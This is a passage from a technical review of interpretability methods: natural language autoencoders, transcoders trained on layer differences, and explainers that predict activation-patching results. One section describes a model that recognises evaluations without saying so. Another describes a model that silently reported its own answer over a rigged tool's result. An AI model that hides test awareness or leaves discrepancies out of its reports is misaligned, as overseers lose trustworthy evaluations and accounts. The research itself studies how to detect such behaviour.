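The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M, a real but small language model. When the chosen content was whether each of 64 words had recently appeared, 44% of the words a new verbaliser mentioned were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP. Separately trained probes read the same content much more reliably, so Dingeto recommends using them to check the verbaliser's claims. Adding the classifiers increased prediction error by 0.010 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14–0.20 nats.

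RECAP has to be part of training, and the content becomes harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. It also covers only the content researchers chose. It doesn't make the model use this content, and patching the content barely changed the model's behaviour. RECAP can make future models easier to check, but researchers can't use it to learn how an existing model divides its work among layers, because it changes what one layer contains.

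### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction could not verify an explanation even if NLAs confabulated less. Good reconstruction shows that a description has enough information to identify an activation, but not that it describes the activation's causal role, meaning what the activation causes the model to do. Similarly, "the third switch from the left" is enough to find a light switch but does not specify which light it controls.

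Šekrst and Geld contrast the reconstruction test with intervention experiments. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Haiku 3.5 seemed to represent "Texas" before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested a prediction about the model's behaviour that could have turned out false. Reconstruction tests no such prediction, and the reconstructor that scores the descriptions trains alongside the verbaliser that writes them. Šekrst and Geld accept that intervention has drawbacks too. The features in the Dallas example came from a substitute model, and each prompt took a lot of work.

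Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene when they steered the model with edited descriptions. They read the experiment with even numbers as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the added vector conveys the content of the edit and the model reacts as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the state that the vector changes affects the model's choice but need not be a belief. The steering experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbaliser, because the researchers could have written both the "rabbit" and "mouse" descriptions themselves, and the difference between the two reconstructions might have steered the model just as well.

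The same disagreement applies to one of the main uses of NLAs, detecting when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated NLA descriptions for 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports 26% for a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for real conversations. The rate rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

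These checks are good evidence that the NLA detects something related to tests. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would also pass all of them. One of the descriptions counted as awareness mentioned only that the text fitted the benchmark's task format, which a model could represent without believing that anyone was testing it.

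Anthropic responds that researchers should not rely on single claims but look for themes, especially those that recur across tokens, and then confirm those themes by other methods. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began to write it, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

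In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. The graph also showed that the model had calculated the answer in advance, and that this answer contributed more to its reply than the tool's result did.

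An NLA can be useful in this way even if most of its specific claims are false, because other evidence supports the final conclusion. The researchers didn't have to think of asking about Russian, as they would have with an activation oracle. But these are selected successes, so they don't show how often a recurring theme is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the value of repetition only for claims about the input text. Neighbouring activations are similar, so a verbaliser could make the same mistake about the model's reasoning at several tokens in a row.

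Even a correct description covers only one point in the model. Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard NLA to read only layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, yet for six secret words it found the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. They also built a version that reads 28 layers at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model follows. To show that, a readout model would have to describe what changes from one layer to the next.

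## Readers trained to describe what layers change

Because layers only add to the residual stream, subtracting the vector before a stack of layers from the vector after it leaves the sum of what those layers wrote:

d = x(M) − x(N) = combined output of layers N+1 to M

In the cups example, a probe on the stream can read "match" at every layer from 3 to 6. A probe on each layer's difference would succeed only at layer 3, which adds the match vector, and at layer 5, which turns it into "yes" or "no". Differences therefore reflect what a layer computes more closely than states do, but they don't show what in the input led the layer to write something, or whether later layers use it.

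### The natural language transcoder

In the LessWrong forum post *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao (2026) trained an autoencoder on such differences and called it a natural language transcoder (NLT). It works like a natural language autoencoder (NLA), except that it describes and rebuilds d instead of a single activation. The name is slightly misleading. Ordinary transcoders imitate how part of a layer turns its input into its output (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024), but the NLT never receives the stack's input, so it can't learn how the stack turns that input into its output.

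The subject model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with 24 layers, and the stack was all 24 of them. Training followed the same two stages as an NLA's. For the warm start, a teacher model wrote a label for each difference, using:

- the text up to that token
- the most likely tokens according to the logit lens, before the first layer and after the last
- the tokens whose scores rose or fell the most
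- whether the prediction became more concentrated, and whether the top token's lead over the runner-up grew

The teacher had to describe, in two or three short bullet points, what the transformer strengthened and suppressed, what ambiguity it resolved and what next-token behaviour it prepared for. The verbaliser learned to produce this description from the difference alone, without the text.

The labels therefore describe computation as a change in token scores. The teacher's labels could record that "of" became more likely after "ranks", but the teacher had no attention patterns or intermediate states to show how this happened.

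The second stage, reinforcement learning, trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor together, using eight descriptions of each difference. Hao then tested the NLT on 5,000 new examples.

| Measure | After the warm start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.119 | 0.503 |
| Cosine between real and rebuilt difference | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| KL divergence between predictions | 5.571 | 2.221 |
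| Same top token as the subject model | 11.9% | 29.5% |
| Overlap among the top five tokens | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The cosine is less impressive than it looks, because the FVE and cosine figures together imply that always guessing the average difference would give a cosine of roughly 0.6. The top-token figure is easier to interpret, because the difference over the whole network and the current token's embedding together determine the model's prediction. The rebuilt difference gave the wrong top token about 70% of the time.

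This first experiment may also differ little from describing a state. The stream's vectors tend to grow with depth, so the difference between the final vector and the embedding is probably mostly the final vector.

### Plausible explanations and correct ones

Hao audited 100 of the NLT's explanations, checking whether each one's prediction of the next-token behaviour was plausible given the text and whether it was right about which tokens the model had promoted or suppressed.

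| | Right about tokens | Wrong about tokens | Share right about tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 20 | 28 | 20 ÷ 48 = 42% |
| Implausible | 28 | 24 | 28 ÷ 52 = 54% |

Only 20 explanations passed both checks. Plausibility was no sign of accuracy in this sample, since the plausible explanations were accurate 12 percentage points less often than the rest. That gap could easily be chance, as a rough 95% interval runs from 32 points worse to 7 points better, but the interval makes it unlikely that keeping only the plausible explanations would improve accuracy by much.

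One type of mistake helps to explain this. The NLT sometimes described a token as promoted because it was among the final top candidates, even though its score had fallen. Suppose the score for "the" drops from 12 to 9 while every other score drops further, leaving "the" as the most likely token. An explanation that the model promoted "the" would fit the text but be wrong about the change, because it would describe the final state instead.

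Explanations could also be too general. Many texts produce similar differences, so the verbaliser could often identify that a noun or a date came next, but not which one. It did best when few continuations were possible, as with "of" after "ranks" or "inch" in a list of pizza sizes. It did worst on word fragments, specific names and messy web pages. Hao plans to repeat the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, which may help with the harder continuations.

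### From the whole network to single layers

The stack was the whole network, so the experiment could not separate one layer's effect from another's. A layer-by-layer version would need differences from individual layers, labels for those differences, and a test of whether each description fits its own layer better than it fits other layers.

The labels are the hardest part. Hao's teacher could rely on the logit lens at the end of the network, where the lens gives the model's actual prediction, but the lens is much less reliable in the middle layers.

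The research newsletter iter.ca describes an attempt to get labels from an existing NLA. The NLA, which was trained on layer 20, described activations from layers 18 and 22, and a language model then summarised how the two descriptions differed. The summaries were poor and mostly picked up details that the verbaliser happened to mention in only one description. Sampling less randomly might reduce this, but the newsletter identifies a deeper problem. An NLA for layer 20 can read layer 22 because the two layers' activations are similar, so it is least able to read whatever is new at layer 22.

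The newsletter suggests training on questions with answers that researchers can calculate:

- Which tokens did the attention heads attend to most between the two points?
- Which tokens became more or less likely?
- How would the output differ if the model skipped this layer?

The third question would address the layer's causal role, which a reconstruction score doesn't measure. The same approach could work for a single attention head, with only that head's output as the difference.

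Later work has verbalised other kinds of difference. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's released NLAs combinations of activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". In four models, when the activations came from the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions named the target word (here "queen") and almost none named the subtracted word ("man"). Among the cases where the activation for the third word ("woman") never evoked the target by itself, 77–82% of descriptions still named the target.

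Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted a model's activations from those of copies fine-tuned to hide a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most copies, and further training on such differences helped with copies the NLA had not trained on. So a verbaliser trained on states can read some differences. But every vector in these experiments came from the layer the NLA was trained to read. A difference between two layers also includes any change in format, the problem iter.ca describes.

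Reading many layers is also not enough to show what each one changes. anicka's *NLA Activation Verbalizer* covers many layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but it describes the state at a layer rather than the change. Bazzani and Mossing had their 28-layer NLA reconstruct layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 instead of layer 24 alone, and found no clear benefit. Their tests mostly measure what an auditor can learn about the model and its input, so they might not detect a better description of what each layer contributed.

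Researchers could test a description of a single layer by using it to replace part of the subject model's computation. *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* does this for one feed-forward block. It first approximates the block with a transcoder and has a language model explain each of the transcoder's neurons in words. Another language model then predicts from the explanations how active each neuron should be, and these predictions replace the real values while the subject model runs. The less the final output changes, the better the result. Researchers could test an NLT for one layer in a similar way, by replacing the layer's real output with the rebuilt difference. A good result would show that the description preserves the information the rest of the model uses, though the reconstructor might still rely on a private code.

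### Predicting what patching would do

Another approach is to train a reader on the results of experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the outcome of activation patching. They call the reader an *explainer*.

One prompt is "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. To patch it, the researchers run the same prompt with "Rome" in place of "Paris" and take the activations at one token from a block of eight or nine neighbouring layers. They average these activations and replace the corresponding activation in the original run with the average at every layer in the block. The explainer receives the original text, the token, the layer numbers and the averaged vector. It must predict whether the subject model's most likely answer would change, and what the answer would be.

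Anyone can check such a prediction by running the patch. If the explainer predicts that the answer will change to "Italy" and it stays "France", the prediction is false. An NLA's claim that a model is planning a rhyme can't be checked this way until someone derives a prediction from it.

In the table, all scores are out of 100. The middle column of scores is an average of F1 for "changed" and "unchanged".

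| Subject model | Explainer | Whole prediction right | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Resulting answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained without the activation | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, no explainer training | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
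| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained without the activation | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, no explainer training | 3.2 | 31.4 | 7.0 |

Training made a large difference, but without the activation, the share of fully correct predictions fell by only 3 to 4 points.

The dataset helps to explain why. Li and colleagues report how many patches changed Llama's answer for each kind of token and each block of layers. From their counts for the test set, the percentages are:

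| Patched token | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject ("Paris") | 94% | 80% | 72% | 27% |
| Relation ("is the capital of") | 57% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Original answer, in the list of options | 67% | 95% | 54% | 7% |
| Any other option in the list | 38% | 26% | 58% | 48% |

The researchers filtered the examples to balance the outcomes, so these are not natural rates. Strong patterns still remain. A rule that predicts the more common outcome in the training data for each combination of token type and block would score an F1 of about 74 on these counts, compared with 77.5 for the trained Llama explainer.

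An explainer could therefore do nearly as well at predicting whether the answer changes by learning where patches usually change it. Such patterns do tell us something about Llama's layers. For example, replacing the subject's last token in the final block rarely changes the answer, presumably because the model has already moved the information it needs to other positions. But these patterns are averages over many prompts, and patching shows them without an explainer.

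The predictions are also subject to the limits of patching the whole stream, and the averaged vector may be unlike any the model normally produces. Asking the explainer also doesn't clearly save compute here, since it is about as large as the subject model and a patch takes only a short run. The method would be more useful if explainers could learn from experiments that take little compute and then predict the results of those that take a lot. Li and colleagues see their explainers as a complement to such experiments and say that high-stakes uses still require more rigorous checks.

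### Explaining itself or another model

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can explain it, an idea they call *privileged access*. The "self" that does the explaining is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model, which stays fixed.

The patching results support the idea, since each model predicted its own outcomes better than the other model did. Qwen scored 64.0 on its own outcomes, compared with Llama's 54.1, and Llama scored 48.6 on its own, compared with Qwen's 41.7. A difference in overall explaining ability could not produce both results.

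But Qwen kept much of this advantage even without the activation, scoring 59.9, still well above Llama with it. A copy of Qwen already has Qwen's knowledge of capitals, including its mistakes, so it can work out the original answer from the text. Removing the layer numbers made no clear difference to either model's scores. The explainer probably didn't need them, because in a separate test Llama could learn to identify both the token and the block from the text and activation 98.7% of the time.

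In another task, the explainers had to describe which inputs activate a sparse autoencoder feature. They trained on features of Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers tested them on new features and on whole activations. A language model compared the feature descriptions with existing labels. For whole activations, the score reflects how well a description predicted where in a text the activation's direction would be active.

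| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a map fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a map starting from random values | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same design and very similar activations, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger 70B model did worse, but it improved greatly when the researchers first fitted a linear map from the subject model's activations to its own. The advantage seems to come from a shared internal format rather than from being the same model. In a similar experiment on Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version explained the original's features better than the original did (57.1 against 43.5). These results favour building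 a layer reader from a copy of the subject model or a close relative, as Hao did.

The feature descriptions hardly depended on the layer. When the researchers gave the explainer a wrong layer number, 75% of the tokens in its descriptions stayed the same. This may be reasonable, since a feature for city names can mean much the same at layer 10 as at layer 20. But it also means an explainer can describe features well without learning how the layers differ.

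The explainers did worse on differences between activations than on whole activations. When the vector was the difference between two prompts' activations at the same layer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0 at explaining itself, compared with 49.7 for whole activations. It had not been trained on either type of vector. The two tests used different texts, so the type of vector may not be the only cause of the gap.

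In a third task, the explainer predicted how the subject model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen was right about itself in 83.4% of cases and Llama was right about Qwen in 58.1%, though this task involves no layers or activations. Bazzani and Mossing cite a less encouraging result, in which several readers that do use activations, including NLAs, were no better than a reader with only the transcript at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A layer reader trained on interventions would therefore need to be compared with a version that receives the text but no activations.
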